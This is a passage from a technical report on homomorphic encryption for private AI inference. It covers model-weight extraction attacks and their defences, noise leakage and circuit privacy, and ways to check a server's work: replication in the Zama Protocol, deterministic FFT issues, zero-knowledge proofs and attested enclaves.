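The owner can add noise to the answers, but the server has to do this before the client decrypts them. This is easy, since the server can add a random number to each encrypted score. Suppose the laboratory adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The hospital finds each weight by subtracting one score from another, so its estimates are typically off by about 0.14. If it repeats every query 100 times and averages the scores, the error falls to 0.014. A doctor who asks only once about a real patient still gets a score that is off by about 0.1.

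Noise therefore works best with a limit on queries, and Narasimhan recommends combining the two. Narasimhan is less hopeful about two other measures. A more complicated scoring formula makes the theft harder but doesn't prevent it. Splitting the secret key among several parties lets them control who receives a score, but doesn't help if they routinely approve every request.

Rounding outputs removes the tiny differences that Carlini and colleagues' attack depends on. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, tested this defense on networks with a few hundred parameters. Rounding to 32 bits changed the outputs by about one part in 10 billion and defeated the original attack in all nine trials. They then adapted the attack to use larger changes in the input, and counted a copy as useful if its average error was no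 more than 50%, which is a loose standard. The adapted attack produced a useful copy in five of six trials with outputs rounded to 18 bits, but in only one of six at 16 bits. In a preliminary test on a network with an extra layer, it still worked at 8 bits. Rounding is also harder for an encrypted service, because CKKS can only approximate the sudden jumps between rounded values.

The most drastic form of rounding is to return only the winning category. *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) does this in a system that lets several organisations build a classifier together without any of them seeing it. Each organisation runs a public language or image model on its own machine and encrypts the resulting features, a list of numbers. The server applies the shared final layer, which it holds only in encrypted form, and picks the highest-scoring category without decrypting the scores. A group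 of the organisations then jointly converts the result so that only the organisation that asked can read it.

If the server returned the scores, a client could recover this final layer with one more query than there are features. When the server returns only the category, the client has to search for inputs at which the category changes. Kanpak and colleagues found that three to five queries per weight were enough to produce a copy with 90% fidelity. For 4 categories and 768 features, that means roughly 9,000 to 15,000 queries, which would take six to ten days at 56 seconds per query, the system's fastest reported speed. They limit how many queries each client may make, but clients who work together can pool their allowances.

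Another approach is to train the model so that it is harder to copy. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, presented the first defence designed specifically against attacks like that of Carlini and colleagues. It encourages neurons to learn similar weights, on the theory that they will then switch on and off together, making their signals harder to separate. In November 2026, Wu, Liu and colleagues showed in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that neurons with similar weights need not switch together. The defence had worked mainly by disrupting the step in which the attacker groups measurements by neuron. With a better grouping rule, Wu and colleagues recovered all the first-layer weights, up to scale, in six protected networks where the old rule had recovered none.

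### A rented server that passes out the weights

Model owners often rent the computers that run their models. An owner who doesn't trust the rental company can encrypt the weights as well as the client's input. With multi-key encryption, the server can combine an input encrypted under the client's key with weights encrypted under the owner's key, and decrypting the result requires both keys. The owner partly decrypts each result and the client completes the decryption, so only the client can read the prediction.

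This stops a client from giving its key to the server, because the client's key alone can't decrypt the weights. But Sperling and Kulkarni (2025), in *SONNI*, found that a dishonest server can more easily help the client by returning the encrypted weights in place of the prediction. The owner can't see what the ciphertext contains, so it partly decrypts it as usual and unknowingly helps the client steal the model. Sperling and Kulkarni call this the Silver Platter attack. The server and client can repeat it until they have every weight.

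The owner can't inspect the result first, because the prediction is the client's private data. Kanpak and colleagues prove a related limit for threshold decryption, where a party with a share of the key who could decide whether to help based on a ciphertext's contents could also win the IND-CPA game. The encryption that protects a patient's data from the server therefore also keeps the people asked to decrypt a result from seeing that it contains stolen weights. In their system, the whole final layer of a four-category classifier fits in a single ciphertext, so one dishonest request could reveal it. They conclude that the server must be honest or someone must check its work.

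Sperling and Kulkarni's defence is to hide test questions among the real data:

1. The client encrypts its input and leaves some positions in the ciphertext empty. The owner fills these with secret test values and shuffles all the positions.
2. The server applies the model to the client's values and a similar random function to the test values, without knowing which are which.
3. The owner multiplies every result by a random number to disguise it, and partly decrypts the disguised results. The client finishes the decryption and returns a hash, a short fingerprint, of the test answers.
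4. The owner compares this hash with one it has computed itself. If they match, it reveals the random numbers, and the client can read the prediction. Otherwise it stops.

A server that replaces results with weights risks overwriting a test answer. Sperling and Kulkarni calculate how often a theft would go unnoticed if the server hid all the stolen weights in a single ciphertext with 1,024 positions:

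| Test positions | 10 weights stolen | 128 weights stolen | 256 weights stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 51% | 24% |
| 32 | 72% | 1.1% | 0.006% |
| 512 | 0.09% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

Their headline figure is much smaller, a 1.51 × 10⁻²⁸ chance of stealing a whole model of 32,768 weights with only two test positions, even if the server takes just one weight per query. But under the same formula, the server could take about 350 weights before the chance of detection reached 50%. If it took the five numbers in the laboratory's model this way, it would go undetected 99% of the time. The defence therefore protects large models much better than small ones.

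Sperling and Kulkarni argue that losing a few weights does little harm, and that a hosting company would not risk its contract and reputation for them. Their argument is plausible for a large neural network. An owner who can't tolerate losing even ten weights could use 512 test positions, but these take up half the ciphertext, compared with 0.2% for two positions.

The defence has other drawbacks. The shuffling and disguising add multiplications, and the protocol doesn't support programs that use rotations, which many encrypted models need. The client also learns where the test positions were and could tell the server, so the owner has to shuffle them again for every query and send the server the model's parameters in the new order. This makes renting a server less convenient. When a test fails, the owner can't tell whether the server or the client cheated, so a dishonest client could get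 an honest server blamed.

### What the noise in an answer reveals

An honest server can leak its weights too, because the noise in a returned ciphertext depends on the computation that produced it. In the toy scheme, (5, 36) is an encryption of 0 under the key 7, with error 1. If the server multiplies it by a secret weight of 3, it returns (15, 7). The client subtracts 15 × 7 from 7 and gets −98, which is 3 modulo 101. This rounds to 0, the correct result, but the client can also see that the error grew from 1 to 3, which reveals the weight.

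The client learns nothing about the weight from the answer, since 0 times any weight is 0. But before rounding, the client sees a 3, and it knows that its own error was 1, so the weight must be 3. It could also have found the weight by comparing the first numbers of the two ciphertexts, 5 and 15.

A scheme has circuit privacy if the key holder can learn nothing about the model from the returned ciphertext beyond the answer. Viand and colleagues call this "server privacy" when the secret is the server's data, such as model weights, and "circuit privacy" when it is the program itself. Ordinary BFV provides neither unless the server takes extra steps.

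*Danger of using fully homomorphic encryption* (2019) demonstrates the problem using Microsoft's SEAL library. In a protocol that finds the entries two private lists share, the party with the key could recover the other party's private data from the noise. SEAL's manual recommended a countermeasure, but the library had no function for it, and designing one correctly took expert knowledge. *Fully Homomorphic Image Processing* (2018) suggests that noise might also reveal how many layers a network has, because each multiplication adds a lot of it.

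The usual countermeasure is noise flooding, as for shared CKKS results, but here the server adds the noise. Before returning the result, the server adds to it a fresh encryption of 0 with a much larger error. If that error is 8 in the toy example, the client sees 11 instead of 3. The client still rounds this to 0, but can't tell how much of the 11 came from the weight.

As with threshold decryption, a strong guarantee requires so much noise that the scheme needs larger parameters. *XONN* (2019) estimates that flooding would make the encrypted part of Gazelle, an earlier system for private predictions, 3 to 3.6 times slower. The server could instead bootstrap the result several times and add a little noise after each round, a method called "soak-spin-repeat". This needs much less noise, but bootstrapping is slow. Researchers have also proposed a less computationally demanding form of protection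 based on careful choice of parameters.

Kanpak and colleagues calculate that, under CKKS, adding as much noise as their security proof requires would erase the answer at their settings. They recommend adding less, about 8 to 12 bits above the existing noise. The client still read the correct category in all 150 tests, because a category needs only a few bits of precision. But this smaller amount doesn't meet the proof's requirement, and nobody knows whether an attacker could exploit the remaining leakage.

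*Private Collection Matching Protocols* (2022) reports that neither SEAL nor Lattigo provides circuit privacy, and its own implementation omits noise flooding, which would provide it, because of the overhead. The paper argues that practical attacks are limited because the noise can carry far less information than the server's data contains. This argument is reasonable for a large database and a complicated computation, but less reassuring for a model with five secret numbers.

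The proof for flooding also covers only clients that generate their keys honestly and send freshly encrypted inputs. In 2022 there was no known way to guarantee circuit privacy against a client that broke these rules. Even with honest clients, the random noise makes the server's outputs differ from run to run, which complicates any check that compares them.

### Clients that break the rules

Malicious clients have more opportunities in mixed systems such as *EncFormer* and FESC, whose security proofs assume that the client handles the intermediate values as agreed.

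According to *SIMC 2.0* (2022), Ryan Lehmkuhl and colleagues showed in 2021 that a client that broke the protocol could reconstruct the server's whole model, with far fewer queries than the best attacks that used only final answers. Lehmkuhl and colleagues argued that a reputable company has reasons to follow the protocol, while its many customers may not. They designed Muse, a protocol that stays secure when the client cheats but the server doesn't. Muse required at least 15 times as much computation and communication as DELPHI, a similar system that trusts both sides. Two successors, SIMC and SIMC 2.0, aimed to reduce both.

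Attacks on systems without such protection also improved. In *Shuffling is Not Enough*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that an attack called SEEK recovered the weights of an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters to within about 0.03%. It used about 500 million queries, or fewer than 50 per parameter.

Shuffling the results is a defence that takes less computation. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes Safhire, in which the server computes each linear layer under encryption and returns the outputs in a secret order. The client decrypts them, applies ReLU and sends them back. It doesn't need to know the order, because ReLU treats each number separately.

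Kim and Lee found that shuffling the outputs hides much less than it appears to. Suppose the client sends a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, and the layer has no added constants. The outputs are then the weights attached to that position. If these are 3, −1 and 2, the client may receive 2, 3 and −1, so it learns all three weights but not which output each belongs to. The encryption noise doesn't hide the weights, because it has to be small enough for an honest client to round away.

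Kim and Lee used 5,712 queries to recover these shuffled weights without error for every layer of an image classifier with 270,000 parameters. They couldn't recover the order of the weights, so they didn't have a complete copy of the model. But the lists of weights were enough to tell apart 20 separately trained versions of the network, and to match 15 fine-tuned models to the versions they came from. The lists also made an imitation trained on the model's answers up to 3.1 percentage points more accurate.

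Safhire's server can add extra noise to its outputs for stronger protection. With noise at 100 times the level that rounding can remove, Kim and Lee still identified all 20 versions, and the classifier's accuracy stayed at 82.2%. At 1,000 times that level, they identified only one in 20, no better than chance, but accuracy fell to 59%.

*RobPI* (2026) points out that fully encrypted inference is safer against such layer-by-layer attacks because the client doesn't take part in the intermediate steps. A model owner who distrusts its clients may therefore find the extra computation worthwhile. But the client can still send unusual inputs. In Kanpak and colleagues' system, the encrypted comparison of scores works only for features within a certain range. If the features are outside that range, the client receives a number calculated from the scores instead of a category, which could reveal more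 about the model. The server can't see that the features are out of range, so the client would have to prove that they are valid without revealing them. The system doesn't yet include such proofs.

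## Checking the server's work by repeating it or proving it

One limitation Belfort lists for Bel-0 is that the server could run a different model from the one the user asked for and return a validly encrypted result. The user would decrypt a fluent answer without knowing which model produced it. Belfort argues that this isn't a weakness of encrypted computing, because conventional AI services don't prove what they run either.

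That comparison is fair for correctness, but less so for privacy. An ordinary provider can already read the prompt, so it learns nothing more by sending a wrong answer, whereas sending one may help an encrypted service read a prompt it otherwise couldn't.

### When a wrong answer becomes a privacy problem

A wrong answer can leak information only when the client's behaviour depends on what it decrypts, as in the reaction attacks on CKKS.

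In systems that keep many people's data under one key, such as the Zama Protocol, a wrong result could also expose someone else's data. The key committee decrypts a program's result for whoever is allowed to read it. If the wrong ciphertext is on record, that reader could see another person's data.

The client can avoid the first danger by checking the ciphertext before decrypting it. If the client then rejects the result, the server learns only that its cheating was noticed, and nothing about the secret key. A range check on the decrypted numbers does not avoid this danger, because its outcome can depend on the key.

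### Repeating the computation

The simplest check is to have someone else run the same program on the same ciphertexts and compare the results. In the toy scheme, adding (12, 9) and (30, 56) gives (42, 65). If one server returns (42, 65) and another returns (42, 90), the client can see that they disagree without decrypting anything. With three servers, the client can accept the majority result.

The Zama Protocol checks computations for blockchain programs by repeating them. The blockchain records only a pointer to each encrypted result, and a group of computers called coprocessors carry out the computation. According to Zama's *Coprocessor* documentation page, each one works independently, stores the resulting ciphertext and can publish a signed digest (a short fingerprint) of it. The Gateway accepts a result only when a majority of coprocessors agree on it, so the check works as long as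 more than half of them are honest.

Zama's litepaper lists five operators, including Zama itself, so three must agree. Another passage gives the number as three, in which case two would be enough. Each operator spends an estimated $15,000 a month on computers for every 10 transactions per second. With five operators, the total is $75,000, of which $60,000 pays for repeating work that one operator could do alone.

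Outsiders can also repeat the computation, because the ciphertexts and programs are public. If three operators conspired to approve a false result, anyone with enough computing power could expose them, though perhaps only after a program had acted on the result. Operators must deposit tokens, which they can lose for misbehaving. Zama says anyone can propose a penalty and the protocol's governance decides each case.

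*FHE-Rollups*, a white paper from Fhenix, another blockchain company, takes a similar approach called an optimistic rollup, in which the system accepts a result unless someone shows that it is wrong. Fhenix chose this because cryptographic proofs would slow the computation down by orders of magnitude.

Programs that use these results can do little to guard against incorrect ones. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security company, audited two token-distribution systems built on Zama's software and listed the integrity of the coprocessors among the systems' trust assumptions. A blockchain program can cancel a transaction when an amount looks wrong, but not when the amount is encrypted.

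The same check would be possible for Bel-0, because Llama's weights are public. A second company would need its own eight GPUs, and each user with an individual key would have to upload the 45 GB of evaluation keys to both companies. The laboratory with the private diagnostic model would have a harder choice, because whoever repeats its computation needs the weights.

### What happens when machines disagree

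If no digest reaches a majority, the Gateway accepts no result and the program has to wait. If one machine's digest differs from the majority's, the others can continue, but that machine holds a wrong ciphertext, and everything it later computes from it will be wrong too.

Zama added tools for this in 2026. *feat(coprocessor): drift detection in gw-listener (M1)* (Eikix, 2026) describes software that records which operator sent which digest and compares the majority's digest with the machine's own. The software raises an alert if the two differ, if every operator has answered without reaching agreement, or if an operator doesn't answer in time. It doesn't stop the machine, fetch the accepted ciphertext or repeat the computation.

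Repairs are a separate step. According to Zama's change log, the company released a script in April that returns a machine's database to an earlier point in the blockchain, and in June it improved how machines reconcile their results. Zama also tests the system with two coprocessors that must both produce the same digest. A monitoring program reports a mismatch immediately and a stalled decision within three minutes.

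A mismatch does not prove dishonesty, because a faulty or differently configured machine could also cause one. This is a good reason to let people decide on penalties instead of taking an operator's deposit automatically.

### Why honest machines can produce different ciphertexts

A reply in the Zama forum thread *How do coprocessors achieve consensus?* describes the computation as "completely deterministic". The mathematics is deterministic, but developers have to ensure that the software is too.

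TFHE multiplies long polynomials with a Fourier transform, which turns one long multiplication into many short ones. Most implementations use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the order of the steps can affect the result. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

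Encryption can tolerate such differences because they become part of the noise. In the toy scheme, (42, 65) and (42, 66) both decrypt to 3. But their digests are unrelated, so comparing digests fails. The machines can't allow small differences either, because later steps round the numbers and split them into digits, which can turn a difference of 1 into a completely different ciphertext for the same message.

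A developer with the GitHub username furkanturan found such differences in Zama's TFHE library while testing Belfort's hardware accelerator. The bug report, *Have a method to select deterministic FFT algorithms for all supported PolynomialSize*, describes how the library chose between versions of the Fourier transform by timing them for about 10 milliseconds, so the choice could vary from run to run. With the same random seed, the library produced a different bootstrapping key in about one run in 10,000 on some AMD processors and about one in 10 on some Intel processors. Most of the differences were tiny, but a few were large enough to make the computation fail.

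Forcing the library to use a single version of the transform fixed the problem in 10,000 test runs. Zama's documentation for a later release, *tfhe 1.6.1*, includes an example in which the developer chooses the transform by hand.

Results from different hardware are harder to match. NVIDIA warns that the same Fourier transform may not give bit-identical results on GPUs with different architectures. Zama's own software also uses different transforms on different hardware. *Let's Talk How TFHE Became Practical*, by Gardrat, Leroy and colleagues, lists a Fourier transform for ordinary processors and GPUs, but an exact whole-number transform for a reprogrammable chip.

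To get matching results, operators also have to agree on the settings and coordinate software upgrades. Until version 1.1 of the library, Zama used different default parameters on GPUs and ordinary processors, so an operator using the defaults on a GPU could not have matched the results of one using them on an ordinary processor.

CKKS makes it easier to check the server's work by repeating it. *Cerium* explains that fast implementations split the scheme's large numbers into remainders modulo several primes and apply an exact transform to the remainders. Whole-number arithmetic gives the same result in any order, even when thousands of processor threads share the work. The machines would still have to convert the model's weights to whole numbers in exactly the same way and perform the same encrypted operations.

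### Randomness that machines can repeat

Some of the differences between honest machines are deliberate. To protect against an attacker who chooses the randomness used for encryption, the server can add a fresh encryption of 0 to each input before it starts computing. But if each machine picks its own encryption of 0, their results no longer match.

*Randomization in FHE and TFHE* (Smart and Walter, 2026) describes a solution for TFHE. Each machine hashes all the input ciphertexts, the program and the position of the input being changed, and uses the hash as the seed for the encryption of 0. In the toy scheme, every machine might derive (5, 36) for the ciphertext (12, 9) and add the two to get (17, 45), which still decrypts to 1. An attacker who alters an input also changes the hash, so they can't predict the effect without trying it.

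Their security proof treats the hash as a perfectly random function and requires each fresh input to come with a proof that it is a properly formed encryption. Since April 2026, the Zama Protocol has changed the inputs to every operation in this way. An example in Zama's *Ciphertexts Rerandomization* also adds a random one-time number to the seed, so a second machine can repeat the work only if it receives that number.

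This method doesn't work for the randomness that hides a private model's weights from the client. In *Practical TFHE Ciphertext Sanitization for Oblivious Circuit Evaluation*, Hwang describes a way to remove everything from a ciphertext except its message, and notes that earlier methods of this kind add randomness throughout the computation.

If the seed came from a public hash, the client could calculate the added noise and subtract it. In the earlier example, the server hid a secret weight of 3 by adding noise of 8, so the client saw 11. A client that could calculate the 8 could subtract it from 11 and learn the weight.

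The seed therefore has to stay secret from the client. The server could share the seed and the weights with a second company, which could then repeat the computation. But then the owner has to trust another company with the model, and the client has to trust that the two companies are not working together. A cryptographic proof could avoid both problems, because the server can prove that it followed the program without revealing the weights or the noise.

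### What the server has to prove

Viand and colleagues combine ordinary homomorphic encryption with a zero-knowledge proof. The client and server agree on a program. The server runs it and returns the encrypted result with a proof that the result comes from the client's ciphertexts, the agreed program and some set of weights within an allowed range. The client checks the proof and decrypts the result only if the proof is valid.

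Verification has to take the client less work than running the model, or the client might as well run the model itself. Fiore (2024), in lecture slides, requires that the client's total work in preparing the input, checking the proof and reading the answer grow more slowly than the work of computing the function.

Alternatively, the client can attach a secret tag to its input. The server computes on the tag along with the data, and the client checks whether the tag on the answer is correct. But only the client can create valid tags, so this doesn't work when the server supplies the model's weights.

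Proof systems are a poor match for homomorphic encryption because they usually do arithmetic modulo one large prime, often of about 254 bits, while the ciphertexts use other moduli. A small example shows why this matters. Suppose the toy scheme's server has to multiply 57 by 89. The product is 5,073, which leaves 23 modulo 101. If the proof system works modulo 10,007, it can't take the remainder directly. The server therefore supplies the quotient, 50, and the proof checks that

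57 × 89 = 50 × 101 + 23.

The proof must also show that the quotient and the remainder are both in the right range, because the equation alone can hold for a wrong remainder. Modulo 10,007, the sum 3,815 × 101 + 24 also equals 5,073, so a cheating server could claim that the remainder is 24. The two range proofs take far more work than the multiplication itself.

In a real system, a CKKS ciphertext can have two parts with 65,536 coefficients each. With a 1,200-bit modulus stored as twenty 60-bit pieces, that comes to about 2.6 million numbers. Viand and colleagues reduce the work of proving by taking remainders only when the numbers are about to outgrow the proof system's prime. For a 60-bit modulus, this cuts the work of proving the remainders to a quarter, and also splitting the modulus into two 30-bit pieces cuts it to an eighth.

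### Why managing noise is hard to prove

Additions and multiplications are the easier operations to prove. The operations that keep ciphertexts short and limit their noise are harder because they involve rounding, splitting numbers into digits and switching to a different modulus, none of which is a simple sum or product. For example, the toy server split 57 into 32 + 16 + 8 + 1 to shorten a ciphertext. For each number in the ciphertext, a proof would have to show that every digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits represent the right number.

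Earlier researchers often avoided steps such as rounding and changes of modulus by using simpler encryption schemes, which are too slow for most applications. One system could not use the result of one multiplication in another. Another, Rinocchio, can work directly with the polynomials used in homomorphic encryption, but as of 2023 it did not support rounding or changes of modulus. Viand and colleagues chose BGV for their system because it needs the fewest such steps. TFHE has smaller ciphertexts, but it relies on floating-point arithmetic, which would make the proof much larger.

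Bootstrapping combines many of these steps. In a test reported in *PP-STAT* (2025), a paper on a system for encrypted statistics, one CKKS bootstrapping took 43.5 seconds, more than 221 times as long as one multiplication, which took 0.2 seconds. These are running times, not proving times, but the proof has to cover all of that work. In Bel-0, every token passes through 32 layers, each with its own bootstrapping.

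Viand and colleagues concluded in 2023 that proofs could be practical for some encrypted computations, but only with proof systems designed for the purpose. Zama now uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that users encrypted their inputs correctly, and a browser can generate these proofs quickly. Zama still considers it impractical to prove the computation itself, because proving would add to the slowdown from encryption. It hopes eventually to replace its majority vote with an open competition in which anyone can run the computation and prove the result.

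If proving took 100 times as long as running the model, a 100-token answer from Bel-0 would take over an hour and a half instead of a minute.

### Whether a proof protects the secret key

Viand and colleagues wanted proofs to protect privacy as well as correctness. They aimed for IND-CCA1 security, which covers attackers who can have ciphertexts decrypted only before they receive the challenge. They believed a client could achieve this by decrypting only results with valid proofs.

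In *What Have SNARGs Ever Done for FHE?*, Walter reports that Manulis and Nguyen showed in 2024 that proving the server ran the right program does not guarantee a well-formed result. The server may have tampered with the ciphertexts before running the program on them, and the result can then be malformed even though the proof is valid.

Manulis and Nguyen repaired the construction by adding proofs that the inputs are properly formed. The repaired construction achieves IND-CCA1, which cryptographers had thought impossible for schemes with a public bootstrapping key. It also meets a stronger definition, in which the attacker can keep asking for decryptions after the challenge as long as the correct answers don't depend on the hidden message. But to keep the final proof short, the server has to prove that it checked the input proofs, which is likely to add a lot of computation. Most practical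 proof systems also aren't the type the construction needs.

Walter found a simpler solution for a common case. A client that encrypts its own query can store the ciphertexts it sent and the program it requested, then check the server's proof against them. A server that changed the inputs will fail this check. Walter calls the resulting property semi-active security. It resembles IND-CPA-D, except that the attacker can submit any ciphertext for decryption if it states how the ciphertext was supposedly produced.

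This is enough for a user who sends a query encrypted under a private key. It doesn't cover the earlier example of several hospitals that encrypt records under one public key, because no single hospital controls all the inputs. Walter also left approximate schemes to later work, so the result doesn't apply directly to CKKS chatbots such as Bel-0.

### What a valid proof says about a private model

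When the weights are secret, the proof shows only that some set of weights would give this result. Viand and colleagues point out that this can be a very weak guarantee. If the laboratory set every weight in its diagnostic model to 0, it could use any constant it chose to give every patient the same score and still provide a valid proof.

The owner of an encrypted database could likewise remove an entry and then prove that it had searched the remaining entries correctly. A caller ID company could hide a number this way, even if its server proved that every lookup was correct.

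The agreed range for the weights is meant to exclude any large enough to make decryption fail, but the server can still choose bad weights within it.

To stop the server from switching models, Viand and colleagues suggest a commitment, which is a short value the server publishes that fixes its weights without revealing them. The client then sends test cases with known answers. If the model does well, the client starts using it, and every later proof has to show that the server used the committed weights.

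The commitment shows that the model hasn't changed since the test, so the client's confidence in the model depends on how good the test was. If the model correctly classifies 90 of 100 test patients, its true accuracy on similar patients is probably between about 84% and 96%. Its accuracy could be much lower for a group of patients missing from the test, and no proof about the computation would reveal this.

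### Test questions without a proof

A client can check the server's work with test questions even if the server can't prove that its answers are correct. Encryption helps because the server can't tell a test from a real query. With a public model such as Llama, the client could run a few prompts without encryption on its own computer and compare the answers with the server's. This is far less work than repeating the encrypted computation. CKKS's approximations may cause some harmless differences between the two sets of answers.

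Occasional tests work well against a server that cheats often, but not against one that cheats rarely. If the server picks the queries to cheat on at random, and cheating always produces a noticeably wrong answer, the chance of catching it at least once is:

| Share of queries with wrong answers | 5 tests | 20 tests | 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Practically 100% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
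| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |

A cheaper model will also answer many questions correctly, so the tests have to include questions on which the two models differ. The server could also look for other clues to which questions are tests. For example, if a client sends all its tests on the first day, the server can run the good model that day and the cheaper one afterwards. The client also has to keep the outcome of each test to itself, because the server can learn from a complaint.

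Other designs, such as Sperling and Kulkarni's defence against model theft, hide test values inside each ciphertext so that every query includes a check. These checks need much less computation than a full proof, but a well-designed attack by the server can defeat them. *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) presents attacks on several schemes that rely on hidden values.

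### Attested hardware

Checking the server's work with a secure enclave requires much less computation than a proof. The server runs the encrypted computation inside the enclave, and the processor signs an attestation, a certificate identifying the program that produced the result. Because the enclave can run ordinary software, it can handle bootstrapping and other noise management without special mathematics. It could also confirm which weights the server used.

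A client that trusts an enclave could have the data decrypted inside it and avoid homomorphic encryption. That would be thousands of times faster in cases like Kun's fraud detector, but a leak from the enclave would then expose the prompt. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (2026), Portnoy and Klosowski of the digital-rights group EFF question whether server-side enclaves solve the privacy problems of AI features in messaging apps.

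If the enclave computes on homomorphically encrypted data, a leak exposes only ciphertexts. The client relies on the hardware to ensure that the answer is correct and, if the client reacts to answers, to protect it against a server that makes up its own ciphertexts. Viand and colleagues considered this division sensible in 2023, because researchers had repeatedly broken enclaves' secrecy, while attestation had mostly withstood practical attacks.

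Memory is a practical obstacle, because enclaves usually have less of it than ordinary servers. *Cerium* puts the evaluation keys for typical machine-learning models at 10 to 50 GB, and the memory needed for Llama 3 8B at 112 terabytes before compression.

The client also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, because the certificate is only as reliable as the signing key inside the processor. Anyone who extracted that key could sign a certificate for a program that never ran, and the cloud company has physical access to the processor. Zama, which runs its key committee in Amazon's enclaves, calls this dependence on hardware "suboptimal" and is working on proofs to replace it.
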